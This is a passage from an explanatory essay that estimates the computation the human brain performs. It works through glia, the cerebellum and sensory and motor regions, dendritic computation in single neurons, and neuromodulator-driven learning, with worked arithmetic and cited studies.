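The clearest evidence that glia can guide behaviour comes from zebrafish. In 2019, Yu Mu and colleagues put fish in a virtual environment where swimming no longer moved them forward. Calcium built up in the glia as the fish's attempts failed, and the fish eventually gave up. Silencing the glia made the fish keep trying for longer, and activating the glia made the fish stop. The glia were in effect counting failures, and a computer can do the same with one slowly changing number.

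Glia also affect learning in mammals. Xiaoning Han and colleagues reported in 2013 that mice given human glial precursor cells as newborns learned several tasks faster as adults than mice given mouse cells. Either extra computation by the glia or better support for the neurons could explain this. However, Cendra Agulhon and colleagues found in 2010 that removing most of the large calcium signals from astrocytes did not change synaptic plasticity in the mouse hippocampus, although smaller signals near the synapses may have survived.

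Carlsmith expects glia to add little, partly because they are about as numerous as neurons and use less energy. If each of 10¹¹ glia needed 1,000 FLOP/s, they would add 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of his central estimate. This figure could be too low because a human astrocyte may touch between 270,000 and 2 million synapses and could treat them separately. But updating a glial variable once a second at each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take only 10¹⁴ updates a second, the same as the number of spikes that would arrive if neurons fired at 1 Hz. Glia would raise the estimate substantially only if they performed complicated calculations at individual synapses many times a second, and the calcium signals researchers have mostly studied are too slow for that.

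## How much of the brain serves sensing and movement?

If large parts of the brain exist mainly to sense the world and move the body, a computer that only reads and writes text could do much of a person's intellectual work without replicating them. How much this would save depends heavily on whether one counts neurons or synapses, because the two are distributed very differently across the brain.

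### Where the neurons are

In 2009, Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved the brains of four men into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that contained a protein typical of neurons, and counted a sample. They estimated an average of 86 billion neurons per brain.

| Region | Neurons | Share of neurons | Share of weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 80% | 10% |
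| Cerebral cortex and its white matter | 16 billion | 19% | 82% |
| Everything else | 0.7 billion | under 1% | 8% |

The total number of neurons in the human brain is not known precisely. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that a sample of four brains can only place the average for men between 73 and 99 billion. The same method gave an average of 67 billion in five elderly women, and nobody has explained the difference. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

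The cerebellum, a tightly folded structure at the back of the head, is best known for coordinating movement. Nearly all its neurons are granule cells, which are tiny and receive only about four inputs each. They send their signals mainly to about 15 million Purkinje cells, which have perhaps 175,000 synapses each. The number of synapses is therefore roughly

(69 × 10⁹ × 4) + (15 × 10⁶ × 175,000) ≈ 3 × 10¹²

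The cerebellum has about 1 per cent as many synapses as the 3.3 × 10¹⁴ that Lennie's figures imply for the neocortex. Its share of spike arrivals could be larger, because that also depends on firing rates. At an average firing rate of 1 Hz, cerebellar synapses would receive about 6 per cent as many spikes as Lennie calculated for the neocortex, and at 10 Hz about 60 per cent as many. The cerebellum's share of the brain's energy use is closer to its share of the brain's weight than to its share of the neurons.

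Removing the cerebellum would cut Carlsmith's estimate of the compute needed to decide when neurons fire by about 80 per cent, because he assigns every neuron the same FLOP/s. It would barely change the number of synapses, which determines the other main part of his estimate. Assigning the same FLOP/s to every neuron probably overestimates the compute needed for a cell with only four inputs.

About half of the surface of the human cortex serves the senses and movement, and vision alone takes up 27 per cent, according to Xie and Alanwar's review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). In macaques, the figures are about three quarters and 52 per cent.

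### Do bigger bodies need bigger brains?

Larger mammals have larger brains, but brain weight grows more slowly than body weight. In 1973, Harry Jerison summarised the relationship as

brain weight = 0.12 × (body weight)^(2/3)

with both weights in grams. Later studies often find an exponent closer to 3/4. Jerison's formula predicts a brain of about 190 grams for a 65-kilogram mammal, a seventh of what a person has. It is tempting to conclude that a seventh of the human brain runs the body and the rest is free to think.

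That doesn't follow, because the average mammal's brain also learns, remembers and plans. The difficulty of controlling a larger body may not even be why larger animals have larger brains. Charles Watson and colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of neurons driving the facial muscles of marsupials and primates rises only with about the 0.18 power of body weight, so an animal ten times as heavy would have about 1.5 times as many. In many groups of mammals, larger brains also have larger neurons, so brain weight exaggerates the difference in neuron numbers.

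Gorillas are a better comparison. They can weigh twice as much as a person, but their brains weigh about 500 grams, a little over a third as much as a human brain. That is enough for sight, hearing, balance and moving a large primate body, as well as whatever thinking gorillas do. Running a body therefore probably takes less than a third of a human-sized brain, though people need additional control for speech and fine finger movements.

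In 2014, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human brain. Only 5.6 billion were in the cortex. About 98 per cent were in the cerebellum, possibly because the trunk is so hard to control.

### Living without a cerebellum

A few people are born without a cerebellum. In 2015, Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who went to hospital with dizziness and nausea. A scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not walked unaided until she was seven, and other people couldn't understand her speech until she was six. As an adult she walked unsteadily and slurred her words slightly, but she was married and had a daughter. Her doctors described her intellectual impairment as mild.

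A brain missing about four fifths of the usual neurons can therefore support conversation and ordinary adult life. But hers was only about the ninth such case in a living person, and the rest of her brain had developed without a cerebellum. Damage in adulthood shows more directly what the cerebellum normally does. In 1998, Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman examined 20 patients with diseases confined to the cerebellum and found problems with planning, abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and spatial memory, as well as blunted or inappropriate emotions.

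Brain scans also suggest that the cerebellum does more than control movement. In 2011, Randy Buckner and colleagues compared activity across the brains of 1,000 resting people. Activity in most of the cerebellum rose and fell with activity in the association areas, the parts of the cortex that are neither primarily sensory nor motor.

### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of the cerebral cortex to stop severe epilepsy in children. Dorit Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had undergone this operation between the ages of three months and 11 years, and compared their scans with those of six healthy adults from the same scanner and 1,482 from an existing collection. In the patients' remaining hemisphere, regions that normally work together still did so, and connections between different networks were stronger than in the healthy adults.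 All six patients had good language skills.

These six had done unusually well. In 2004, Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues reported on 71 children, many of whom had intellectual disabilities before surgery. Among the 53 whose IQ they could compare before and after surgery, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34, fell by more in 11 and rose by more in 8. Some children improve because seizures in the diseased hemisphere are no longer disrupting the healthy one. In 2022, Michael Granovetter and colleagues found that patients with one hemisphere averaged above 80 per cent on word and face recognition tests, but did worse than matched controls.

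The operation removes about 8 billion neurons, less than a tenth of the brain's total, but close to half of its synapses. Half a cortex can be enough for a wide range of cognitive tasks, but it usually isn't enough for normal sight and movement. Patients generally can't see one side of their visual field and have a weak hand with poor finger control, although most can walk. The sensory and motor functions of the lost half are the hardest to replace, while the remaining half can take over language and reasoning more easily.

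That flexibility depends on age. Adults who lose the left hemisphere usually have severe and lasting problems with language. In children, the disease may also have caused some functions to shift to the healthy hemisphere before surgery.

### Ten bits a second

Researchers can also study how much of the brain's work is sensory and motor by measuring behaviour. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second. They calculate how many bits it takes to specify what a person did, counting only differences that matter to the task, and divide by the time taken. Meister told the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which corresponds to about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10).

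| Task | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---:|
| Typing English | 10 characters a second at about 1 bit each | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 18 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | 1 bit for each 0.2 seconds of extra reaction time | 5 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second at about 1 bit each | 28–45 |

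The figure for the lights comes from a pattern William Hick found in 1952. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes, reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of choices, so each doubling of the choices adds the same delay.

The senses take in far more. The voltage of a cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, has a range about 100 times its noise and can change about 20 times a second. Its capacity is therefore

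20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits a second

and the 6 million cones in one eye have a combined capacity of about 1.6 × 10⁹. Zheng and Meister compare this with 10 bits a second and get a ratio of about 10⁸. The ratio would be smaller further along the pathway. They put the capacity of the optic nerve at 10⁸ bits a second or less, and Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate of about 10⁷, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. That still leaves at least a million bits entering the brain for every bit of deliberate behaviour.

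Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected to this limit in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). According to Xie and Alanwar, they accept that it appears to hold for deliberate thought, but argue that it leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they say involves most neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei's examples in The New York Times (2024) were standing, walking and recovering from a trip. Jiang's example in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) is turning a Rubik's cube, where the choice of which face to turn counts towards the 10 bits, but the grip, muscle coordination and corrections from touch do not.

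Those details could easily contain more information than the choice. If a person set each of 100 muscles independently to one of eight levels, ten times a second, the commands would carry 3,000 bits a second. Real muscles work in groups, so the true figure could be much lower, but it would probably still exceed 10 bits a second.

If Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right, a machine that only thinks could omit most of what the nervous system transmits. But the claim that movement involves most neurons depends on treating the cerebellum mainly as a motor organ, and Buckner's results make that doubtful.

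Zheng and Meister also use their figure to estimate how much a person can learn. Someone taking in 10 bits a second for 100 years would receive less than 4 gigabytes, and the genome could add at most about 0.8 gigabytes. They estimate that the brain's synapses could store about 50 terabytes, or 10,000 times as much. This calculation leaves out what people learn but can't report, such as how to balance on a bicycle, and the conclusions they store. A chess player who works out the best reply to an opening receives no new information, but remembering the reply takes up storage and saves working it out again.

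### Short answers and long calculations

Even if people act on only 10 bits a second, choosing those bits can take any amount of computation. Each prime factor of RSA-240, the number mentioned earlier, has about 400 bits, so a person could report one in 40 seconds at 10 bits a second. Finding the factors took 900 years of processor time, which is roughly 3 × 10²⁰ operations if a core performs 10¹⁰ a second. That is about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations for each bit reported. A chess position with 32 legal moves gives a player a choice worth at most 5 bits, whether the player guesses or analyses for an hour.

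Some decisions need only small networks. Zheng and Meister point to a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of how macaques make simple perceptual choices. They also cite AlexNet, which used 650,000 units to sort an image of 1.2 million bits into one of 1,000 categories, or about 10 bits. They consider it unexplained why slow, deliberate thought should need billions of neurons.

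They suggest that the prefrontal cortex may contain thousands of small modules for different tasks, such as checking a car's mirror or judging the distance to the kerb. A person would use only a few at a time, so behaviour would be slow even though the brain could do many things. If so, the idle modules, like silent neurons, would add little to a compute estimate.

### What could a designer leave out?

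Many cognitive tasks need neither sight nor limbs. A mathematician can prove a theorem and a lawyer can draft a contract entirely in words and symbols. People paralysed from the neck down can still do this work, and adults blinded by strokes in the primary visual cortex on both sides can still converse and reason. People can also learn much about the visible world without sight. Xie and Alanwar report that people born blind largely agree with sighted people about the shape, size and texture of animals, and differ most about colour.

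However, blind people may still use the visual cortex. In people born blind, it responds to sentences. In 2004, Amir Amedi and colleagues asked people to think of a verb to go with a noun they heard. Magnetic pulses over the visual cortex caused more errors in blind people but not in sighted people. The fact that blind people can do something therefore doesn't prove that they could do it without the visual cortex. But sighted people manage the same task without its help, so the region may contribute because it is available rather than because language requires it.

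Sighted people may also use perceptual regions to think. In 1999, Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues found that magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex slowed people's answers when they compared striped patterns from memory with their eyes closed. A design that left out this region might therefore lose some spatial reasoning as well as sight. But roughly 2 per cent of people report having no visual imagery, so conscious mental pictures can't be essential to most thought.

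Excluding the regions that serve sensing and movement could reduce an estimate based on spikes arriving at synapses by anywhere from almost nothing to about half. A reduction by half, from 10¹⁵ to about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, assumes that a designer could drop the cerebellum and the whole sensory and motor half of the cortex, and that firing rates are similar across regions. The reduction would be almost nothing if most of those regions also do work that thinking requires. Counting neurons instead would give a reduction of about 90 per cent, but only because it treats a granule cell with four inputs as equal to a cortical neuron with thousands.

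No single percentage within this range is justified, partly because the answer depends on which tasks a system has to do. A system that reads maps or assembles furniture needs some form of vision, although a computer might need far less computation for it than the brain uses. Cortical maps are also a crude guide, since they label each area by what it mainly responds to and can't show what else depends on it.

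People who live with one hemisphere still have its sensory and motor areas, which may have helped it take over the work of both hemispheres. Their example therefore doesn't justify halving the estimate again, because that would leave a designer with a quarter of the cortex and no sensory or motor areas.

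## How much does a single neuron compute?

Even if a designer could leave out much of the brain, each remaining neuron might compute far more than a spike count captures. Counting one FLOP per arriving spike treats the cell as a point neuron, a model that adds its weighted inputs at a single point and ignores the cell's shape. But a real neuron's branches can transform signals before they reach the cell body. Estimates of the extra computation range from about 10 per cent to a factor of two million.

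### Inputs that don't simply add

Even a branch with no special channels doesn't add its inputs exactly. An excitatory synapse opens channels that pull the local voltage from about −70 millivolts at rest towards 0, and less current flows as the voltage gets closer to 0. If the open channels conduct g times as well as the resting membrane, a steady input raises the voltage by

70 × g ÷ (1 + g) millivolts

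One synapse with g = 1 raises the voltage by 35 millivolts, but two at the same spot raise it by 47 rather than 70. They would interfere less on separate branches. Timing matters too, because signals from the tip of a branch reach the cell body later and more spread out in time. In 2010, Tiago Branco and colleagues found that a row of synapses on one branch has a larger effect when they activate from the tip inwards than in the reverse order.

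Many branches also contain voltage-sensitive channels and can produce their own spikes. Much of the debate concerns NMDA receptors, which sit beside AMPA receptors at excitatory synapses. At the resting voltage, a magnesium ion blocks the NMDA receptor's channel. Current flows only if glutamate has bound to the receptor and the voltage has already risen enough to push the magnesium out. That current raises the voltage further, which unblocks more NMDA receptors nearby. If enough neighbouring synapses are active together, this produces an NMDA spike. *Synaptic integration and NMDA spikes in a layer 5 pyramidal neuron model* (Farinella, Gleeson and colleagues, 2011) describes the spike as a local rise of 40 to 50 millivolts lasting 50 to 100 milliseconds. The spike probably stays near the active synapses, because receptors elsewhere have no glutamate.

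Dendritic spikes may be common. Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites produced five times as many spikes as cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times as many during exploration.

### Branches as small neurons

In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues proposed that a pyramidal cell works like a small network with two layers. Each branch adds its own inputs and passes the sum through an S-shaped function s. The cell body adds the results and applies a second function g:

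output = g(Σⱼ αⱼ s(Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the activity of input i, wᵢⱼ is its weight on branch j, and αⱼ is how strongly branch j affects the cell body. Suppose a branch contributes 1 if at least four of its inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Four active inputs then have an effect if they share a branch, but none if they are on four different branches. A point neuron with equal weights would respond the same way in both cases.

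Poirazi's team tested the formula on a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell. It explained 94 per cent of the variation in the cell's output, compared with 82 per cent for a single layer, so simple addition explained most of the variation. The test was also fairly lenient because, according to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, early studies of this kind predicted average firing rates rather than the timing of individual spikes.

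In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues reported an unusual kind of dendritic spike in human cortex that is largest when the input just reaches the threshold and shrinks as the input gets stronger. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a simulated dendrite with spikes of this kind that responds to either of two groups of inputs but not to both together, a function called "exclusive or".

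No point neuron can compute XOR. To stay silent without input, the neuron needs a threshold above 0. To respond to either input alone, it needs two weights that each exceed the threshold. But then their sum also exceeds the threshold, so the neuron fires when both inputs are active, when it should stay silent. A computer needs only two FLOPs for XOR, since it equals (x − y)² when x and y are each 0 or 1. Gidon's result therefore shows that one neuron can do something that would otherwise take several, but not that it does a lot of computation.

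### Imitating one cell with a deep network

The best-known evidence that single neurons are much more complex comes from a 2021 paper by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, reprinted in Beniaguev's (2023) thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*. They trained artificial neural networks to imitate a single neuron and looked for the smallest network that could do it accurately.

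The cell was a simulation based on a three-dimensional reconstruction of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of rat cortex. The simulation used thousands of differential equations to calculate the voltage along the cell's branches. The researchers spread excitatory and inhibitory synapses evenly over the branches and activated them at random, at rates that rose and fell over time. They generated more than 200 hours of simulated activity. The network had to use the incoming spikes to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

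The researchers used temporally convolutional networks, which apply the same learned weights to a moving window of recent input. The first layer detects patterns in the incoming spikes, and each later layer combines the patterns from the layer before. The researchers also fitted networks to two simpler cells, an integrate-and-fire neuron (a basic point neuron) and the same layer 5 cell without NMDA currents. They gave the second cell more frequent input to keep its firing rate the same.

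| Simulated cell | Network that imitated it | Input window | Accuracy for spikes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1 hidden unit | 80 ms | 0.997 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA currents | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 43 ms | 0.991 |
| Full layer 5 cell | 7 hidden layers of 128 units | 153 ms | 0.991 |

The accuracy figure is the chance that the network assigns a higher probability of firing to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. For the full cell, the network also explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage. The team had set an accuracy of 0.991 as the standard for a good fit, and only networks with five to eight layers met it.

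The network needed depth mostly because NMDA receptors interact with the shape of the dendritic tree. Cells with synapses on only part of the tree were easier to imitate, and a single branch with nine synapses needed only four hidden units. The seven-layer network also correctly predicted responses to clustered and synchronised inputs that it had never received, so it had learned more than the statistics of its training data.

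A model with an accuracy of 0.991 can still predict many false spikes, because real spikes are rare. A neuron that fires once a second is silent for 999 milliseconds out of 1,000, so a false alarm rate of 0.2 per cent would add about two false spikes for every real one. A stricter standard might therefore require a larger network.

### From one cell to 10²¹ FLOP/s

Carlsmith used an early version of this work to calculate how much computation a brain of such neurons would need. Each unit in the network receives signals from 35 moments in time. The first layer has 1,278 inputs, and each of the next six has 128:

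first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million

next six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 3.4 million

The total is roughly 10 million multiply-adds per millisecond, or 10¹⁰ a second. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, so simulating the cell takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that makes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central estimate.

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, had reached a similar figure in a 2015 blog post. He treated neurons as small convolutional networks and estimated 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, which he called a lower bound. The agreement is mostly a coincidence, because Dettmers assigned almost all of the computation to the cerebellum, whereas the other calculation extrapolates from a cell in the cortex.

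That extrapolation is hard to defend, because most of the brain's neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum. *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* reports that adding up its inputs predicted a simulated granule cell's voltage with 95 per cent accuracy. Counting only the cortex's 16 billion neurons would lower the total to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Even this is probably too high, because layer 5 pyramidal cells are among the largest in the cortex.

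Energy use also suggests that the network does far more arithmetic than the cell needs to do its job. Carlsmith calculates that the brain can use at most about 10²⁰ ATP molecules a second. At 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, each molecule would have to power the equivalent of 20 FLOPs, in addition to everything else neurons use energy for.

### A model a thousand times smaller

Beniaguev and his co-authors wrote that their network gave only an upper limit on the neuron's complexity, since they had tried just two types of network and training might have missed smaller solutions. They suspected that the limit was fairly tight, because they had found a very simple network for the integrate-and-fire neuron with the same method.

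This bound was not tight, since a much smaller model in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) met the same standard on the same data. The model keeps a few running memories, each of which fades at its own learned rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates the memories based on their current values and the new input. The convolutional network has no memory, so it must process a long window of past input again at every step.

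| Model | Parameters |
|---|---:|
| Convolutional network | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| Fading-memory model | 53,000 |
| Fading-memory model with branches | 8,104 |

The last version adds up the inputs on each branch, then sends only the totals to the small network. Its success suggests that inputs within a branch add nearly linearly and that most of the complexity arises when branches combine. Accuracy fell sharply when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, so the combining needs to be nonlinear. Grouping neighbouring synapses correctly also mattered, since the model did worse when the researchers assigned inputs to the wrong branches.

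If each of the 8,104 parameters is used in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the model needs about 1.6 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, roughly a thousandth of the earlier figure for the same cell. Modelling all the neurons in the cortex this way would take 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. An even smaller model may be possible.

Both models imitate a simulation that may differ from a real neuron. Nobody knows how well the detailed simulation would predict a neuron's spikes in a living animal, because experimenters can't yet record all the inputs to the neuron's dendrites. The choice of input also matters. Carlsmith cites a 2018 study by Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues, who gave a simulated pyramidal cell input patterns like those in a living brain. Adding the inputs and applying one nonlinear function to the sum predicted the cell's voltage with more than 90 per cent accuracy. But predicting voltage is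 easier than predicting spikes to the millisecond, so the two results don't directly conflict.

A more basic objection is that these models measure how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron, not how much useful computation the neuron does. As Carlsmith points out, needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane doesn't mean that a hurricane can do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and his colleagues suggested testing this directly by teaching a real pyramidal cell a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano told Open Philanthropy that he was very sceptical that a cortical neuron could do this.

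A larger version of Spieler's model, with 150 memories and about 100,000 parameters, can learn hard tasks. It correctly judged whether a path connected two dots in a picture of 16,384 pixels 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, it learned by a method that real neurons probably can't use, and Spieler and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about biological cells.

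### Why the shape of the tree matters

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason to expect dendrites to add little to a neuron's computation. Dendrites form a tree, in which each input belongs to one branch and branches meet only on the way to the cell body. The number of nonlinear steps therefore can't exceed the number of inputs.

Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. He allows 1 FLOP for each addition and a generous 10 for each nonlinear function. A point neuron needs 1,000 FLOPs to add the inputs and 10 to decide whether to fire, a total of 1,010. Dividing the inputs among ten branches gives

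10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

The last two terms are for adding the ten results and for the final decision. The branches add only 11 per cent. If each branch received all 1,000 inputs, the additions alone would take 10,000 FLOPs. The seven-layer network is so large partly because its connections are unrestricted in this way.

The argument is much weaker for an estimate that counts arriving spikes. With 1,000 inputs at 1 Hz, one spike arrives per millisecond on average, so a program needs one addition per millisecond instead of 1,000. But if a branch's voltage keeps changing between spikes, the program may have to recalculate every branch each millisecond. The table compares the two ways of counting, and its last column applies the second to 10¹¹ neurons.

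| Branches | FLOPs per step, adding all inputs | FLOPs per millisecond, adding only spikes | Whole brain, adding only spikes (FLOP/s) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,010 | 11 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 1,120 | 121 | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 2,110 | 1,111 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1,000 | 12,010 | 11,011 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |

In the first way of counting, ten branches add 11 per cent to the computation. In the second, they multiply it by 11, and a hundred branches multiply it by about 100.

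A program could avoid some of this work by skipping quiet branches. If a neuron has 100 branches with ten inputs each, a branch receives a spike once every 100 milliseconds on average. If the program must recalculate a branch for 20 milliseconds after each spike, about 18 of the 100 branches need recalculating at any moment. NMDA spikes last longer than 20 milliseconds, but they should be less frequent because they require several inputs at once.

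The same approach would reduce the computation needed to run the model by Spieler and colleagues. Their smallest version had 5,329 parameters, of which 2,925 were weights for incoming spikes. A program could use each of those weights only when a spike arrives, leaving about 2,400 parameters to use every millisecond. That takes roughly 5 × 10⁶ FLOP/s per cell, or 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the cortex, which is just inside Carlsmith's range.

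### Are human neurons more complex?

The cell in these experiments came from a rat, and human neurons have larger dendrites. Tore, Monni and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, report that the dendrites of a pyramidal cell in layers 2 and 3 total about 11.6 millimetres in length in people and 5.5 in rodents. Signals in the human cells fade more on the way to the cell body, so the branches act more independently of one another. The researchers suggest that one human neuron could perform computations similar to those of a multilayered network of rodent neurons.

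In 2024, Ido Aizenbud and colleagues measured a neuron's complexity by how hard it is to imitate with an artificial network. Human pyramidal cells were harder to imitate than rat ones, mainly because of their larger and differently branched dendrites and their more strongly nonlinear NMDA receptors. However, this difficulty depends partly on the type of network, as the thousandfold difference between the two models of the rat cell shows.

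Counting independent branches suggests a smaller gap between the species. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, simulated human cells could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in rat cells. Under the assumptions in the table, a neuron with 25 branches needs 286 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 3 × 10⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's budget allows up to 10⁶ FLOP/s per neuron. The human cell would exceed that budget only if the two-layer model left out something that takes a lot of computation.

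### Do artificial dendrites help?

If dendrites gave neurons a large computational advantage, adding them to artificial networks should improve performance. Spyridon Chavlis and Poirazi reported in 2025 that networks with dendrite-like structure learned accurately with fewer parameters than ordinary ones. But these networks also had sparser connections, and Chavlis and Poirazi didn't separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of nonlinear branches.

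*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a 2026 study by Xundong Wu, Poirazi and others, did separate them. The researchers gave each artificial neuron K branches. Each branch computed what an ordinary artificial neuron would, and the neuron sent out only the sum of the branches' outputs. To keep the comparison fair, they divided the number of neurons by √K. For example, a layer of eight ordinary neurons with eight inputs each has 64 weights. A layer of four neurons, each with four branches of four inputs, also has 64 weights and needs the same number of multiplications.

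With equal computation, the dendritic networks sorted photographs into 1,000 categories about as well as ordinary networks, and sometimes slightly better, as long as they had at least a quarter as many neurons. The researchers saw the same pattern after removing 85 per cent of the weights, and in other types of network. They concluded that the gains in earlier studies probably came from sparse connections and less redundancy.

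The branches helped by reducing the number of signals the networks had to send. With 16 branches per neuron, a layer passes on only a quarter as many numbers. This could save a lot of the energy used for communication, which would explain why dendrites are useful to a brain even if they don't make it more capable for a given amount of computation.

In these experiments, performance depended mainly on the number of weights, whether they belonged to many simple neurons or to fewer complex ones. If that is also true of the brain, an estimate based on spikes arriving at synapses already covers most of what dendrites contribute. But the artificial neurons exchanged graded numbers rather than spikes, and had no equivalent of an NMDA spike that lasts 50 milliseconds. Dendrites could matter more for tasks that depend on the order and timing of inputs.

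## What do neuromodulators add?

A neuron can respond differently to the same inputs depending on the chemicals around it. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and acetylcholine can make a silent neuron fire rhythmically or determine whether an active synapse changes its weight. Neither a wiring diagram nor a spike count shows these effects. Even so, most of what neuromodulators are known to do would take little computation to reproduce. The main reason for doubt is the large number of peptides, small protein-like molecules that many neurons release.

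### Slow signals to many cells

In ordinary signalling, a neurotransmitter crosses a gap of about 20 nanometres and opens an ion channel within milliseconds. Neuromodulators often spread further and reach many cells. They act mostly through receptors that start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell, so their effects begin slowly and can last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes. The reactions may alter the cell's ion channels, how likely it is to release neurotransmitter, or how readily its synapses change strength. Small groups of neurons deep in the brain supply the best-known neuromodulators. One such group, the locus coeruleus, has roughly 50,000 neurons in people and sends noradrenaline to most of the brain.

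The clearest demonstrations come from the stomatogastric ganglion, the circuit that moves a crustacean's stomach. *Cellular, synaptic and network effects of neuromodulation* (Marder and Thirumalai, 2002) describes how three types of neuron that normally fire in rhythm fall silent when experimenters cut off the circuit's supply of neuromodulators. Adding any one of eight substances starts a rhythm again, and each substance produces its own characteristic pattern from the same neurons and connections.

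The effects also differ between cells. When the experimenters isolated one type of neuron from the rest of the circuit, dopamine silenced it, serotonin had no effect, and a drug that mimics acetylcholine made it fire in slow bursts. In another type, all three made existing bursts faster and larger. *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) concludes that the wiring provides only a minimal structure, from which neuromodulators build the working circuit.

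This makes it harder to work out a brain's behaviour from its wiring alone, but it doesn't imply much extra computation. A program could store a set of parameters for each chemical state and simulate the same 30 neurons with whichever set applied, which would take more memory but hardly any more arithmetic. Reusing one circuit may even save neurons, because an animal without neuromodulators might need a separate circuit for each pattern.

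### Learning from a delayed reward

An animal often receives a reward seconds after the action that earned it, when the spikes responsible are long over. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review a family of learning rules that solve this problem. When incoming spikes coincide with activity in the receiving cell, the synapse sets a temporary chemical flag called an eligibility trace. The weight changes only if a broadcast signal arrives before the trace fades:

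Δw = η × z × M

Here η is the learning rate, z is the synapse's own trace and M is the broadcast signal, such as the reward received minus the reward expected. Researchers call this a three-factor rule because the change depends on the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the broadcast signal.

Suppose η is 0.1, an unexpected reward gives M = 0.5, and each trace starts at 1 and fades with a time constant of 2 seconds. A synapse that was active 1 second before the reward has a trace of 0.61, so its weight rises by 0.030. One that was active 4 seconds before has a trace of 0.14 and gains only 0.007. A synapse whose receiving cell stayed quiet has no trace and doesn't change, even though the same dopamine reaches it. If the reward is smaller than expected, M is negative and the first two synapses weaken.

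In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found direct evidence for such a trace in the mouse striatum, a region that helps select actions. They activated individual synapses and released dopamine at various delays. The dendritic spines grew only if the dopamine came between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the activity.

### Four chemicals and four settings

In 2002, Kenji Doya proposed that each of four neuromodulators controls one quantity that any system learning from rewards must set. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from a course at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, explains the proposal and later evidence.

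| Neuromodulator | Proposed role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error, δ | Expecting 3 and getting 5 gives δ = 2 |
| Serotonin | Time horizon, γ | A reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its value if γ = 0.9, and 90% if γ = 0.99 |
| Noradrenaline | Exploration, β | With options worth 1 and 2, the learner picks the better one 73% of the time if β = 1, and 99% if β = 5 |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | The learner averages over about 10 recent experiences if α = 0.1, and 100 if α = 0.01 |

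The role Doya proposed for dopamine has held up best, but he took it from earlier recordings. His proposal for serotonin has some support too. Serotonin neurons fire more while rats wait for food or water, and several laboratories have found that activating these neurons makes animals more persistent in pursuing delayed rewards. But serotonin also seems to affect how animals switch between choices, and a 2021 study linked it to the learning rate, which Doya had assigned to acetylcholine.

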